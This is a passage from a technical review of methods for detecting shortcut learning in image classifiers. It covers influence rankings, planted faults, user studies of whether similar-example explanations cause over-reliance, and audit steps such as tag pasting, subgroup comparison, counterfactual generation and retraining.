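The calculation also shows how much each region contributes. Achara and colleagues group the resulting maps by k-means, or by a method that lets an image belong to several groups. In one test, they trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs on data in which 90% of the patients with fluid were women and 90% of those without it were men. The shortcut maps concentrated on the shadow of the breast or on lower regions outside the lungs. In a test on hair colour, the network had misclassified nine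 of one group's ten most typical photographs, and nine of the ten showed men.

To check whether the regions mattered, Achara and colleagues weakened the network's internal signals from the shortcut regions and strengthened those from the task-relevant regions. For one of the chest X-ray networks, this narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst subgroups from 37 percentage points to about 24, and raised overall accuracy by 3 points. Masking the shortcut regions in the images instead gave weaker results. With tissue images from different hospitals, masking widened the gap, probably because differences in staining and scanning affect the whole image.

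These results help describe a shortcut, but someone has to name the attribute before the method can start. Achara and colleagues suggest first using a method that finds subgroups with high error rates, then testing candidate attributes one by one.

### Planting faults to test detection

Case studies of successful searches don't show how often such searches fail. Adebayo and colleagues therefore trained faulty and normal networks and compared their explanations. The networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, or identified ten dog breeds. To make the faulty networks, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They confirmed which networks relied on the added signal using their spurious score, which measures how often adding the signal switches a network's answer to that class.

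One of the tested methods ranks training images by influence functions. For an input that contained the signal, more of the top-ranked training images also contained it when the network was faulty than when it was not. This held for the tag, the stripes and the blur, so an engineer who already suspected one of these could have found useful evidence.

An engineer who doesn't suspect a shortcut might look only at inputs without the signal. For such inputs, the researchers report that a statistical test found no significant difference between the rankings from faulty and normal networks. They show this result as a tick and explain what a tick means only for another method, but their text supports the same reading here. They conclude that choosing an input that contains the signal is the critical step.

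How likely an engineer is to choose one by accident depends on how common the signal is. If 2% of X-rays have a tag, the chance that 20 random X-rays include at least one is

$$1-0.98^{20}\approx0.33$$

and the engineer would still have to notice the tag among the neighbours.

Adebayo and colleagues also found that the faulty networks did better on the identical class test, meaning that more of the top-ranked training images belonged to the input's class. This is expected, because the tag appeared in only one class and the network treated it as a sign of that class. They warn that the test could therefore give "illusory confidence" in a faulty model.

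To make the calculation manageable, the researchers trained a linear model to imitate each deep network and used the linear model to compute the influence rankings. The linear models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the networks' outputs, so some of the failures could be due to imperfect imitation. Two other methods gave similar rankings, with average correlations of 0.88 and 0.76.

The experiments are also relevant to SpRAy because they tested four attribution methods, though not layer-wise relevance propagation. On the hand X-rays, the attribution maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for identifying the tag, but only 0.13 to 0.21 for identifying the blur. The maps also tended to highlight the tag in normal networks that ignored it. Clustering such maps could therefore produce a "tag" group for a classifier that ignores the tag, and no "blur" group for a classifier that relies on the blur.

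ACE, an automatic alternative, cuts images into segments and clusters the segments into candidate features. The cutting step isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

### Would people reject a faulty model?

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, or knew the subject well. Some participants saw attribution maps, some saw scores for user-defined concepts, some saw the most influential training images, and a control group saw no explanation. Only some of them knew about the possible spurious signal. These were the median answers:

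| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

None of the groups unaware of the signal clearly rejected the faulty model. Among the groups that knew about it, only the one with concept scores did.

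The influential images made uninformed participants more cautious about the faulty model than the control group was, a statistically significant difference. But the images had the same effect on opinions of the normal model. The median was 3 in every condition, which suggests that the images lowered people's confidence without helping them tell the two models apart, although medians can hide differences between individuals.

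### Marking the region inside a training image

Influential training images leave the reader to work out which part of each image mattered. Bacha and George mark that part, using a method they call training feature attribution:

1. Compute the gradient cosine between the test image and every training image.
2. Choose training images with very high scores, which should help the network classify the test image correctly, or with very low scores, which should harm it.
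3. For each chosen image, calculate how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly.
4. Repeat step 3 on noisy copies of the image and average the results.

In the notation used earlier for gradients, the map for a training image $x_i$ before averaging is

$$\nabla_{x_i}\cos\big(g(x,y),\;g(x_i,y_i)\big)$$

Bacha and George used a map that shows which parts of a training image link it to the test image, whereas an ordinary attribution map explains the network's response to the test image. The same training image can therefore have a different map for each test image. For a training photograph of a person with a dog, the map highlighted the person when the test image showed a person, and the dog when it showed a dog.

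They checked the maps on CIFAR-10 by taking images that they had kept out of training and replacing all but the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour. They trained the network for one further step on the masked image and measured the change in its loss on the test image. For comparison, they did the same while keeping random pixels. A negative number means that the step helped:

| Pixels kept | Highest-scoring pixels | Random pixels |
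|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 |
| 20% | −0.078 | +0.083 |
| 50% | −0.066 | −0.009 |
| 70% | −0.100 | −0.079 |

Each row averages 1,000 pairs of images, and the difference is statistically significant in every row except the last. The maps therefore identify pixels that would help in the next step of training. This does not show that those pixels shaped the finished network. Showing that would require masking them in the original training data and retraining from scratch.

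To test the maps on a shortcut, Bacha and George trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows. The sheep photographs used for training had a red square in the lower right corner. The test photographs had no square, and the network often classified sheep as cows. For one such error, an ordinary attribution map highlighted the sheep, which could not explain the mistake. The most influential training image showed a sheep with a red square, and its map highlighted the square.

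The test image didn't contain the spurious feature, so this addresses the situation in which the rankings in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments failed. The map was essential, because any sheep photograph from that training set would have had a square. But the investigators also started from a misclassified sheep, and there might have been no such error to examine if the test photographs had contained the same squares as the training photographs.

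In their quantitative test, they trained networks to recognise dogs, ships and cars, varying the share of training dogs with a coloured patch from 0% to 100% in 17 steps. They also added the patch to ships in the test data. As the share of patched dogs rose, the networks misclassified more of the patched ships, and more of the highest-scoring pixels in the harmful training images fell inside the patch. This is evidence that the method can locate a patch, but they examined only five test images per network, all chosen because they had the patch.

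### Known and unknown faults

Whether explanations can reveal an unknown fault depends partly on what counts as revealing it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply to Adebayo and colleagues, argues that some explanations may be effective and proposes a way to compare different types on the same scale. But the engineer in the knee example has no normal model for comparison and must still notice that something is wrong, so a measurable difference between the explanations of faulty and normal models is not enough.

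Ebert and colleagues provide a rare count of how often neighbours help in that position. They sampled 200 comments that the toxicity model had misclassified and found 28 of the errors puzzling. For each, they looked at the five nearest training comments with the label the model had predicted. They found a plausible reason for six of the 28 errors when they used BERT's last-layer representation, and for 22 when they used the attribution lists. For example, the model had classified "fine with me . ck" as toxic, and the neighbours contained swear words broken up with spaces or punctuation, which left "ck" as a separate piece.

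Ebert and colleagues acknowledge that these judgements are subjective. Words chosen by their statistical association with the predicted class also explained 20 of the errors, so the advantage of attribution over simple word counts may be due to chance. The gap between 22 and six is much larger, and it suggests that neighbours are more likely to expose an unsuspected shortcut when similarity is measured only on the features that affected the prediction. Even then, the attribution method must be able to detect the feature and a person must be able to recognise it, which rules out many faults like the blurred backgrounds.

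## Do similar examples help people judge a model, or only make them trust it?

Most people who see similar examples are deciding whether to act on one prediction, such as "arthritis", rather than auditing the classifier. The examples might help them catch errors, or might only make every prediction look better supported.

Studies of this question measure three different outcomes:

- trust, which researchers measure by asking people for ratings or by counting how often they accept predictions
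- decision accuracy, which is how often people accept right predictions and reject wrong ones
- the ability to predict what the classifier will answer.

### Why more trust is not enough

Let $e$ be the share of predictions that are wrong, and let $a_{\text{right}}$ and $a_{\text{wrong}}$ be the shares of right and wrong predictions that a person accepts. Then

$$\text{decision accuracy} = (1-e)\,a_{\text{right}} + e\,(1-a_{\text{wrong}})$$

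Suppose a knee classifier is right about 80 of 100 X-rays, and a doctor who cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones accepts 70% of both. The doctor's decision accuracy is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. If seeing similar X-rays leads the doctor to accept 90% of both, accuracy rises to 74%, but the doctor is no better at spotting errors and now accepts 18 of the 20 wrong diagnoses instead of 14. Accepting a wrong output is called over-reliance. Trust ratings and overall accuracy may not reveal it, so studies need to report the acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs, $a_{\text{right}}$ and $a_{\text{wrong}}$, separately.

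*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) tested explanations other than similar examples, and measured how often people switched to an AI's suggestion when it differed from their first choice. With text explanations, people with no experience of AI switched 76.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. People with experience switched less often, but the gap between right and wrong suggestions was larger, at 51.1% and 36.9%.

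### Trust in a detector of faulty tiles

Liu and Arık ran two user studies of the examples that their clustering method retrieves. In the first, 18 people completed 316 trials with photographs from CIFAR-100. Each trial showed a test photograph and 12 training photographs, three from each of four sources, and the person picked the most similar one. Random picks would have chosen each source about 79 times.

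| Source of the training photographs | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Clustering method | 130 |
| Random, same narrow class as the test photograph | 117 |
| Nearest neighbours at the last hidden layer | 56 |
| Random, same broad class as the prediction | 13 |

People chose the neighbours from the last hidden layer less often than chance, although the network computes its answer from that layer. They preferred the clustering method, which also uses shallower layers, so the examples they found more plausible were not necessarily more faithful to the network.

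The second study measured trust. A network classified photographs of magnetic tiles as defective or not defective, and 16 people rated their trust in its predictions from 1 to 5, over 419 trials. With each prediction they saw three training images, without labels:

| Source of the three images | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Clustering method, same class as the prediction | 3.91 |
| Clustering method, any class | 3.67 |
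| Random, same class as the prediction | 3.01 |
| Random, same type of defect as the test image | 2.95 |
| Random | 2.59 |

The gap between 2.59 and 3.91 is far too wide to be due to chance. But Liu and Arık didn't separate ratings of correct predictions from ratings of wrong ones. The network was 94% accurate, so if they chose test images at random, only about 25 trials would have involved a wrong prediction, or about five for each source of images. That is too few to tell whether the examples also raised trust in wrong predictions.

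One proposal is to judge similar examples by whether they make people more inclined to accept the prediction, "which need not be correct". By that standard, examples count as good even if they persuade an inspector to pass a cracked tile. This is a reasonable measure of how plausible an explanation is, but a poor measure of whether it is useful to the inspector.

### Familiar objects and unfamiliar dogs

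In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) measured decision accuracy instead. They asked 320 members of the public whether labels from ResNet-34, an image network, were correct. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence score. Some people also saw an attribution map, and others also saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class. Another group also saw a heatmap of the most prominent object, which a separate network made without using the classifier.

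The network had classified a third of the photographs correctly and a third wrongly. The researchers had altered the remaining third, almost invisibly, to make it fail. These are the average scores:

| Shown as well as the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Attribution map (GradCAM) | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Attribution map (Extremal Perturbation) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
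| Prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, which consists largely of everyday objects and animals, people shown nearest neighbours did significantly better than those shown GradCAM or the prominent-object heatmap. On dog breeds, they did significantly worse than people shown no explanation. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so rejecting every label would have scored about 67%, higher than any group scored on the dogs.

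Whether similar examples help people judge a model or only make them trust it seems to depend on what people already know. In one ImageNet example, the network labelled a bee-eater, a colourful bird, as a lorikeet. The nearest training examples were real lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, so people could see the mismatch. When the network confused a Gordon setter with a mountain dog, the neighbours looked almost the same as the dog in the photograph, and few people know the breeds well enough to notice the mistake.

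Knowledge doesn't always have this effect. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), a study of language models, people who couldn't solve a problem themselves judged answers much better with an explanation than without. Those who knew how to solve it were most accurate when they saw only the answer.

The dog result also depends on the mix of photographs. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice, people who saw neighbours scored 82.9% on dogs, the best result of any group. An automatic rule that accepted every label above a confidence threshold scored 81.1%. In practice, the network classifies about 71% of the dog photographs correctly and confidently. People who saw neighbours or attribution maps tended to accept more labels, which raises their score when most labels are right, as in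 the doctor example.

Neighbours also did better in a small follow-up with 11 machine-learning researchers. The six who saw neighbours averaged 76.7% on ImageNet, and the five who saw GradCAM maps averaged 68.0%. No experts worked without an explanation, so this result supports neighbours over attribution maps but not over showing nothing.

### Predicting the classifier's answer

Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, tested whether neighbours help people to predict what a classifier will do. Their classifier sorted photographs into those about baseball and those that were not, most of which showed other sports. In three rounds of 20 photographs, 149 people gave their own label for each one, predicted the classifier's answer, and then learnt what it was. From the second round on, one group also saw the photograph's four nearest neighbours, whatever their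 class. These are the average numbers of correct predictions:

| Round | Group without neighbours | Group with neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no neighbours for anyone) | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 14.3 |

The advantage in the last round is highly significant, but the classifier was right about 14 of the 20 photographs in every round, so anyone who labelled the photographs correctly and assumed the classifier would do the same would have scored 14. After 40 photographs with feedback, the group with neighbours beat this strategy by 0.3 of a photograph on average.

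People used the neighbours to make their predictions. These improved most on photographs whose neighbours mostly belonged to the class that the classifier chose, and got worse on photographs where few did. People seem to have expected the classifier to choose the most common class among the neighbours. The neighbours were only a rough guide, because Glasgow and colleagues found them on a two-dimensional map of the photographs, while the classifier used all 4,096 numbers in each representation.

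The neighbours also changed people's own labels for the photographs. In the first round, before seeing any neighbours, one group labelled 98.9% of the photographs correctly. This fell to 92.4% and 93.4% in the next two rounds, while the group that wasn't shown neighbours stayed at about 98%. For one photograph, 99% of people who weren't shown neighbours gave the right label, but only 56% of those who were shown them did. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people had begun to "mechanomorphize" themselves, judging the picture as the machine would. If the same happened in a hospital, a doctor's reading would no longer be an independent check on the classifier.

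### Accepting the wrong bird

The clearest evidence of harm comes from *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022). Participants again accepted or rejected labels, this time for 200 bird species as well as for ImageNet. About 60 people tested each type of explanation, and half of the labels were wrong.

One of the classifiers took a vote among the 20 nearest training images, and its explanation showed up to five of those that had voted for the winning species. These neighbours really had determined the answer, unlike those in the 2021 study. Another classifier, CHM-Corr, reordered the 50 nearest images by comparing small patches before taking the vote. Its explanation drew boxes around the five pairs of patches that had counted. A separate group saw CHM-Corr's neighbours without the boxes. The table shows the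 results for birds, some of which follow from the published accuracy and acceptance rates:

| Explanation | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | 90% | 59% | 65.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 96% | 67% | 64.8% |
| CHM-Corr neighbours, no boxes | 93% | 61% | 65.7% |
| CHM-Corr neighbours with boxes | 86% | 47% | 69.7% |

People who saw nearest neighbours accepted more labels, both correct and incorrect, than people who saw no explanation, and their decisions were no more accurate. In a study that measured only trust, this would have looked like an improvement.

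*PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites the earlier study as showing that people accepted wrong bird labels 81.5% of the time. But that figure is the share of all labels, right and wrong, that people accepted. They still accepted 67% of the wrong labels.

Each group judged a different classifier with its own set of photographs, so the gap between 59% and 67% may be partly due to the photographs. This may also explain why neighbours did badly on ImageNet in 2022 (75.8% accuracy, against 81.6% with no explanation) after doing well there in 2021. The effect of the boxes marking matching patches is easier to interpret, because both CHM-Corr groups saw neighbours from the same classifier. The boxes helped people reject wrong labels for birds but made no significant difference on ImageNet.

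Nguyen and colleagues suggest two reasons why people tend to accept a label when shown ordinary neighbours. The images resemble the input as a whole, whether or not the label is right, and they also resemble one another, so people have little reason to doubt the label. The boxes sometimes fell on the background, which may have made people less sure of the label. If so, boxes might also help people notice when a classifier relies on backgrounds, but the researchers didn't test this.

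They also calculated how accurate the decisions would be if the classifier decided the cases in which it was confident and people decided the rest. With the nearest-neighbour classifier for birds, accuracy would be 86.7%, slightly below the 87.4% for using the confidence threshold without people. On ImageNet, people improved accuracy from 86.0% to 87.2%.

The pattern extends beyond pictures. The 2025 review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* reports that explanations by example often make people rely more on predictions, even when the predictions are wrong. It also cites a survey which found that user studies of explanations often have conflicting results.

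### One neighbour from each likely class

A tern that a classifier has wrongly labelled "Caspian tern" can look very much like the five Caspian terns shown as its nearest neighbours. The person checking the label may not know that other tern species look just as similar. In *PCNN*, Nguyen and colleagues therefore replaced the five neighbours from the predicted species with one from each of the five species the classifier ranked most likely.

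They tested this on 60 people from their own university. Half of the labels were wrong, and each person judged 30 birds:

| Neighbours shown | People | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five from the predicted species | 33 | 91.0% | 22.3% | 54.6% |
| One from each of five species | 27 | 79.8% | 49.3% | 64.6% |

People who saw the rival species caught more than twice as many errors, but they also rejected about one in five correct labels, up from one in eleven. Every participant saw neighbours, so the study can't show whether the new display is better than showing none.

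The improvement in overall accuracy depends on half of the labels being wrong. The classifier itself was 88.6% accurate. If people accepted and rejected labels at the same rates in ordinary use, their decision accuracy would be

$$0.886\times 0.910+0.114\times 0.223\approx 83\%$$

with neighbours from the predicted species, and

$$0.886\times 0.798+0.114\times 0.493\approx 76\%$$

with neighbours from rival species. The remedy would therefore lower accuracy, and accepting every label would beat both displays. Rival species give the better result only when more than about 29% of the labels are wrong.

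Overall accuracy gives equal weight to accepting a wrong label and rejecting a right one, but one mistake may be more serious than the other. Of 1,000 labels in ordinary use, about 114 would be wrong. If people were shown rival species, they would catch about 31 more of these errors but also reject about 99 more right labels. This would be worthwhile if missing an error did more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right label, as it might in screening for a serious disease. People might also accept labels more readily once they found that errors were rare, which would change both figures.

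Rival neighbours, the nearest training examples from the other class, would be less useful for detecting a shortcut. If a classifier relied on a hospital tag, the nearest X-ray of a healthy knee might be one of the few healthy ones that also had a tag. A doctor would then see tagged X-rays from both classes and might conclude that the tag hadn't affected the prediction.

### Typical examples instead of close ones

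Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, also changed which examples people see. Their task was to judge a network's readings of handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script that the participants didn't know. For each class, the method prepares a standard of comparison and then chooses examples:

1. It uses LIME to find the regions that matter for the network's predictions, and keeps those that matter across the class as a whole.
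2. It makes a typical image of the class by taking the median brightness of each pixel over the training images.
3. It shows the three training images of the predicted class that differ least from the typical image in the important regions.

The formula in the last step compares the candidates with the typical image, not the new one. The three images show what a digit of the predicted class normally looks like, so a reader can see when the new digit doesn't fit. The reader can learn little from them about why the network put the new digit in that class.

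In the user study, 98 people judged 36 readings, half of them wrong. One group saw ordinary nearest neighbours and the other saw the typical examples:

| | Nearest neighbours | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of right readings (1–5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Rating of wrong readings (1–5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Share of correct judgements | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Seconds per digit | 15.7 | 12.9 |

The typical examples made people more sceptical of the system's errors but not of its right answers. The rival species in *PCNN* did not have this selective effect. Trust in the system did not differ significantly between the groups, so measuring trust alone would not have revealed this benefit, or the harm in the bird study.

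The improvement is modest, and it comes from one set of clean, centred digits with little background variation. Ford and Keane acknowledge that the method may work less well on natural photographs, where the median of many images may be unrecognisable. Their study also lacked a group without examples.

### Simulated participants

User studies are slow and expensive, so some researchers have begun to replace the participants with AI models. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, gave adapted versions of five earlier studies to 14 models that can process both text and images, and checked whether the models ranked the types of explanation the same way people had.

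One of the five was *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), by Valerie Chen and colleagues. Participants used personal data to classify people by income, or short biographies to classify them by profession. According to Kenny and colleagues, similar examples were the only kind of explanation that improved participants' overall performance. Valerie Chen and colleagues think that examples interfered less with participants' own intuitions than scores for individual features did. The examples were also a strong warning when the AI had misclassified both of them. This suggests that any display of neighbours should also show whether the classifier gets them right.

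For the income task, people had been most accurate with two nearest neighbours, less accurate with no AI advice, and least accurate with AI advice and feature scores. Kenny and colleagues gave each model 26 sets of 16 cases under each of these conditions. The rankings from all 14 models correlated positively with the human ranking.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Three conditions can be ranked in only six ways, and half of those correlate positively with any given ranking. Only four models reproduced the human order exactly, and only eight had a correlation whose margin of error excluded zero. Fourteen positive results would be very unlikely if each model had ranked the conditions at random, but models with similar training may well share the same biases. On the biographies, the models were already so accurate without advice that explanations could help only a little, and Kenny and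 colleagues left that task out of their main results.

Agreement was higher, on average, for a study of how explanations persuade people to watch a film, and nearest-neighbour explanations were the most persuasive type there too. But a model that ranks explanations correctly by persuasiveness or average accuracy may still accept far more or far fewer wrong predictions than people do. Kenny and colleagues compared only rankings, and they recommend using simulations to supplement human studies.

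### Errors are not the same as shortcuts

None of these user studies planted a shortcut and checked whether people noticed it, which Adebayo and colleagues did with 200 participants. The wrong predictions were mostly ordinary confusions between similar birds, dogs or digits, along with errors on the deliberately altered photographs in the 2021 study.

Asking people to accept or reject labels is also a poor test of whether they have noticed a shortcut. Suppose a classifier diagnoses arthritis from the tag, and a knee has both the tag and arthritis. A doctor who accepts the diagnosis without noticing the tag is scored as right, while a doctor who notices it in all the neighbours and rejects the diagnosis for that reason is scored as wrong.

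Glasgow and colleagues' task would be easier to adapt. Doctors could look at the neighbours of several X-rays and then predict the classifier's answer for a healthy knee with a tag. Those who had understood the shortcut would predict "arthritis", even though they knew the knee was healthy.

The 2022 study by Nguyen and colleagues contains a natural example that such a test might use. Their nearest-neighbour classifier labelled a photograph of an ibex, a wild goat, as a parachute because the training photographs of parachutes had similar clouds in a blue sky. The neighbours could have helped someone work out that the sky caused the mistake. But participants only had to say whether the label was right, and they could see that it was wrong without considering the sky.

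## Which further tests show what the model relies on?

To find out whether a classifier relies on a feature that its neighbours or clusters have brought to light, an investigator has to separate that feature from everything that normally accompanies it. Four kinds of test do this:

- Add the feature to an image, or remove it, and measure the change in output.
- Compare accuracy across subgroups, including those in which the feature and the label disagree.
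- Generate a version of the image that changes the classifier's answer, and look at what had to change.
- Retrain the classifier on data in which the feature no longer goes with the label.

### An audit with invented numbers

All the numbers in this audit are invented. A classifier was trained to detect arthritis on 10,000 knee X-rays, half of which show arthritis. A hospital tag appears on 60% of the X-rays that show arthritis and 5% of those that don't. On 1,000 new X-rays with the same proportions, the classifier is 89.7% accurate. The engineer checking it doesn't know about the tag.

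The engineer starts with the 24 healthy knees that the classifier diagnosed as arthritic and retrieves the five nearest training examples for each. Of these 120 neighbours, 98 (82%) have a tag, compared with 60% of all arthritic training X-rays. The engineer can hypothesise that the classifier relies on tags, although the tagged X-rays might also share a scanner. If tags had been no more common than usual, the classifier could still have relied on them, because the final layer can give a large weight to a feature that barely affects the distance between X-rays.

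Next, the engineer clusters the training images. One cluster contains 1,200 X-rays, and 1,140 of them have a tag. It includes 150 of the 250 tagged healthy knees in the training set, so the pattern extends well beyond a few errors. If no such cluster had appeared, the representation might still have encoded the tag, with the tagged X-rays spread across several clusters.

The engineer then pastes the tag onto 100 untagged X-rays that the classifier had diagnosed as healthy, and 70 of the answers switch to "arthritis". This gives a spurious score of 0.70, between Adebayo and colleagues' thresholds for a normal and a reliant model. Pasting a plain grey rectangle of the same size in the same place switches only three answers. The knees are the same in both tests, so the tag itself must have caused most of the changes. Removing the tag from X-rays of 100 correctly diagnosed arthritic knees switches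 34 answers, so the rest of the image was enough for the other 66.

If pasting the tag had not changed the classifier's output, it could have been because the pasted tags looked too different from real ones or because the classifier relied on the scanner instead.

The fourth step is to compare subgroups, and the fifth is to retrain the classifier. Before retraining, the engineer pastes and removes tags at random until half of the X-rays in each class have one. The pasted tags must look like the real ones, or the new classifier could learn that a pasted tag means "healthy".

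| X-rays | Number | Original classifier correct | Retrained classifier correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthritic, tag | 300 | 291 (97%) | 264 (88%) |
| Arthritic, no tag | 200 | 130 (65%) | 168 (84%) |
| Healthy, tag | 25 | 6 (24%) | 21 (84%) |
| Healthy, no tag | 475 | 470 (99%) | 442 (93%) |
| All | 1,000 | 897 (89.7%) | 895 (89.5%) |

The subgroups show whom the shortcut harms, which is mainly healthy patients with a tag. They also provide a check on the pasting test. The original classifier is right about 99% of untagged healthy knees, and 30% of its "healthy" answers survive a pasted tag. If real tags have the same effect, its accuracy on healthy knees with tags should be about

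$$0.99\times0.30\approx30\%$$

The observed 24% is close to this, so we need not assume that these patients differ in some other way. But with only 25 patients, the true accuracy could be from about 10% to 45%. For the same reason, equal accuracy in all four subgroups would have been weak reassurance, and it would not have ruled out shortcuts that divide the patients differently.

Retraining shows that the X-rays contain enough information to diagnose arthritis without the tag. A second pasting test changes only four of 100 answers. Overall accuracy hardly changes, so an ordinary test would not have revealed either the fault or the repair. If the worst subgroup had not improved, the original classifier might still have relied on the tag, because the new one could have found another shortcut or the joint could be too hard to read from so few examples.

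### When an edit changes more than one thing

A tag is easy to paste, but adding a disease or changing the angle of an X-ray requires an image generator, which may change other things too. Cooke and colleagues had radiologists inspect 800 chest X-rays edited by RoentMod. The radiologists judged 93% to be realistic, but saw no real X-rays for comparison. Unrequested enlarged hearts appeared in most images edited to show fluid in the lungs and in 35–50% of the images for the other findings. Cooke and colleagues also warn that edits may contain changes too subtle for people to see.

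Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, use three checks on an image generator:

1. When they request no change, the generator should return the same image.
2. When they make a change and then reverse it, they should get the original back.
3. Separate classifiers should detect the requested change and find the patient's other attributes unchanged.

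Their own generator, RadCF, did very well on part of the third check. When they used it to change the direction from which an X-ray was taken, a classifier detected the new direction in 99.6% of cases. But another classifier's prediction about fluid around the lungs matched the original label in only 72.6%. Some of those mismatches may be the checking classifier's own errors. This is a weakness of the check, since the classifiers used for it can rely on shortcuts too.

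### When a subgroup is too small

Comparing subgroups requires no artificial images, but it needs labels for the suspected feature and enough examples of each combination of class and feature. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, published in April 2026, Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender examined what happens when both labels and examples are scarce. They used nine versions of five image collections. Eight of the versions had 1,000 images for training and validation, and each of the smallest subgroups made up 1% of these, or eight training images and two validation images.

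One classifier was trained to detect cancer in tissue images from two hospitals, where the hospital was strongly linked to the diagnosis. It was 99% accurate on the validation images. On test images with equal numbers in each subgroup, its accuracy was 55.3% on average and 9.2% in the worst subgroup.

Two images are also too few for choosing between repaired classifiers. Suppose that a classifier is right about 40% of a subgroup. It has a 16% chance of getting both validation images right, so if a developer tries 20 such classifiers and their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is

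$$1-0.84^{20}\approx0.97$$

Delzer and Bender found that, for one repair method and one collection, choosing the classifier with the best validation score was hardly better than choosing at random.

Delzer and Bender also tried to find the subgroups with SpRAy, which clusters attribution maps. It labelled nearly all the images correctly when the spurious feature was background brightness, but they couldn't get usable labels for four of the nine versions. In a fifth version, SpRAy identified 30 unsmiling faces as having a bold watermark, but only six did. Some clusters reflected features nobody had planned to study, such as a black bar across a few tissue images. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they usually drew the cluster boundaries by hand on a plot. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the spurious feature could have obtained the same results.

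### Searching for a change that switches the answer

Unlike a pasting test, a counterfactual explanation can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. A program searches for a small, realistic change to the image that makes the classifier switch its answer, and a person looks at what changed. If adding only a tag makes the classifier label a healthy knee "arthritic", the person has found a shortcut.

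Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, use such images to repair classifiers. Their method is counterfactual knowledge distillation, or CFKD:

1. Generate a counterfactual for each training image.
2. Ask a "teacher", such as an expert in the field, whether the core feature has changed.
3. If it hasn't, add the counterfactual to the training data with the original label.
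4. Retrain the classifier, and measure how many of its new counterfactuals the teacher accepts as changing the core feature.

In the knee example, step 3 would add images of healthy knees with tags, labelled "healthy". CFKD can therefore create conflict cases even if the original data contain none. In another test, Bender and colleagues replaced the teacher's answers with random ones, and the classifier's accuracy fell to chance, so the improvement depended on the teacher's judgement and not just on the extra images.

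CFKD's results also depended on the program that generated the counterfactuals. On artificial pictures of squares, CFKD raised the average accuracy across subgroups from 51.1% to 94.5% with the researchers' preferred generator, but another generator left it at 51.1%. On tissue images, two generators made the classifier worse. If a search finds no shortcut, the generator may have failed to reveal one that exists.

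In the 2026 study, Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other methods that use subgroup labels. DFR retrains the final layer on equal numbers of images from each subgroup. Group DRO gives more weight to subgroups with a high loss. P-ClArC removes from the representation the direction that corresponds to the spurious feature, and RR-ClArC penalises the classifier for responding to that direction. Averaging their results over the nine versions gives these figures:

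| Method | Average accuracy over subgroups | Accuracy in the worst subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the highest average accuracy in six of the nine versions, but its lead over RR-ClArC was much smaller in the worst subgroup. In one version with tissue images, CFKD left average accuracy unchanged at 75.4% but lowered accuracy in the worst subgroup from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender couldn't work out why, because they lacked the expertise to judge whether the generated tissue looked right.

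This does not independently confirm CFKD, because Delzer and Bender also co-wrote the 2025 paper, and CFKD's average accuracies are identical in the two papers on every dataset they both report. The comparison also gave every method information that an auditor would rarely have. CFKD's teacher was a network trained on balanced data, and the other four methods received correct subgroup labels. DFR was at a particular disadvantage because it normally uses fresh images but here had to reuse training images. In most versions it had only 32 of them, and the classifier usually classified them all correctly already.

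### A repair is not a diagnosis

In *ShortcutProbe*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) try to repair the classifier without subgroup labels or a teacher. They collect images that the classifier assigns to the same class, some correctly and some wrongly. They then search the last layer's representation for a few directions that alone are enough to produce that answer. They treat these directions as shortcuts because images from different classes share them, and they retrain the final layer so that the directions no longer predict the label.

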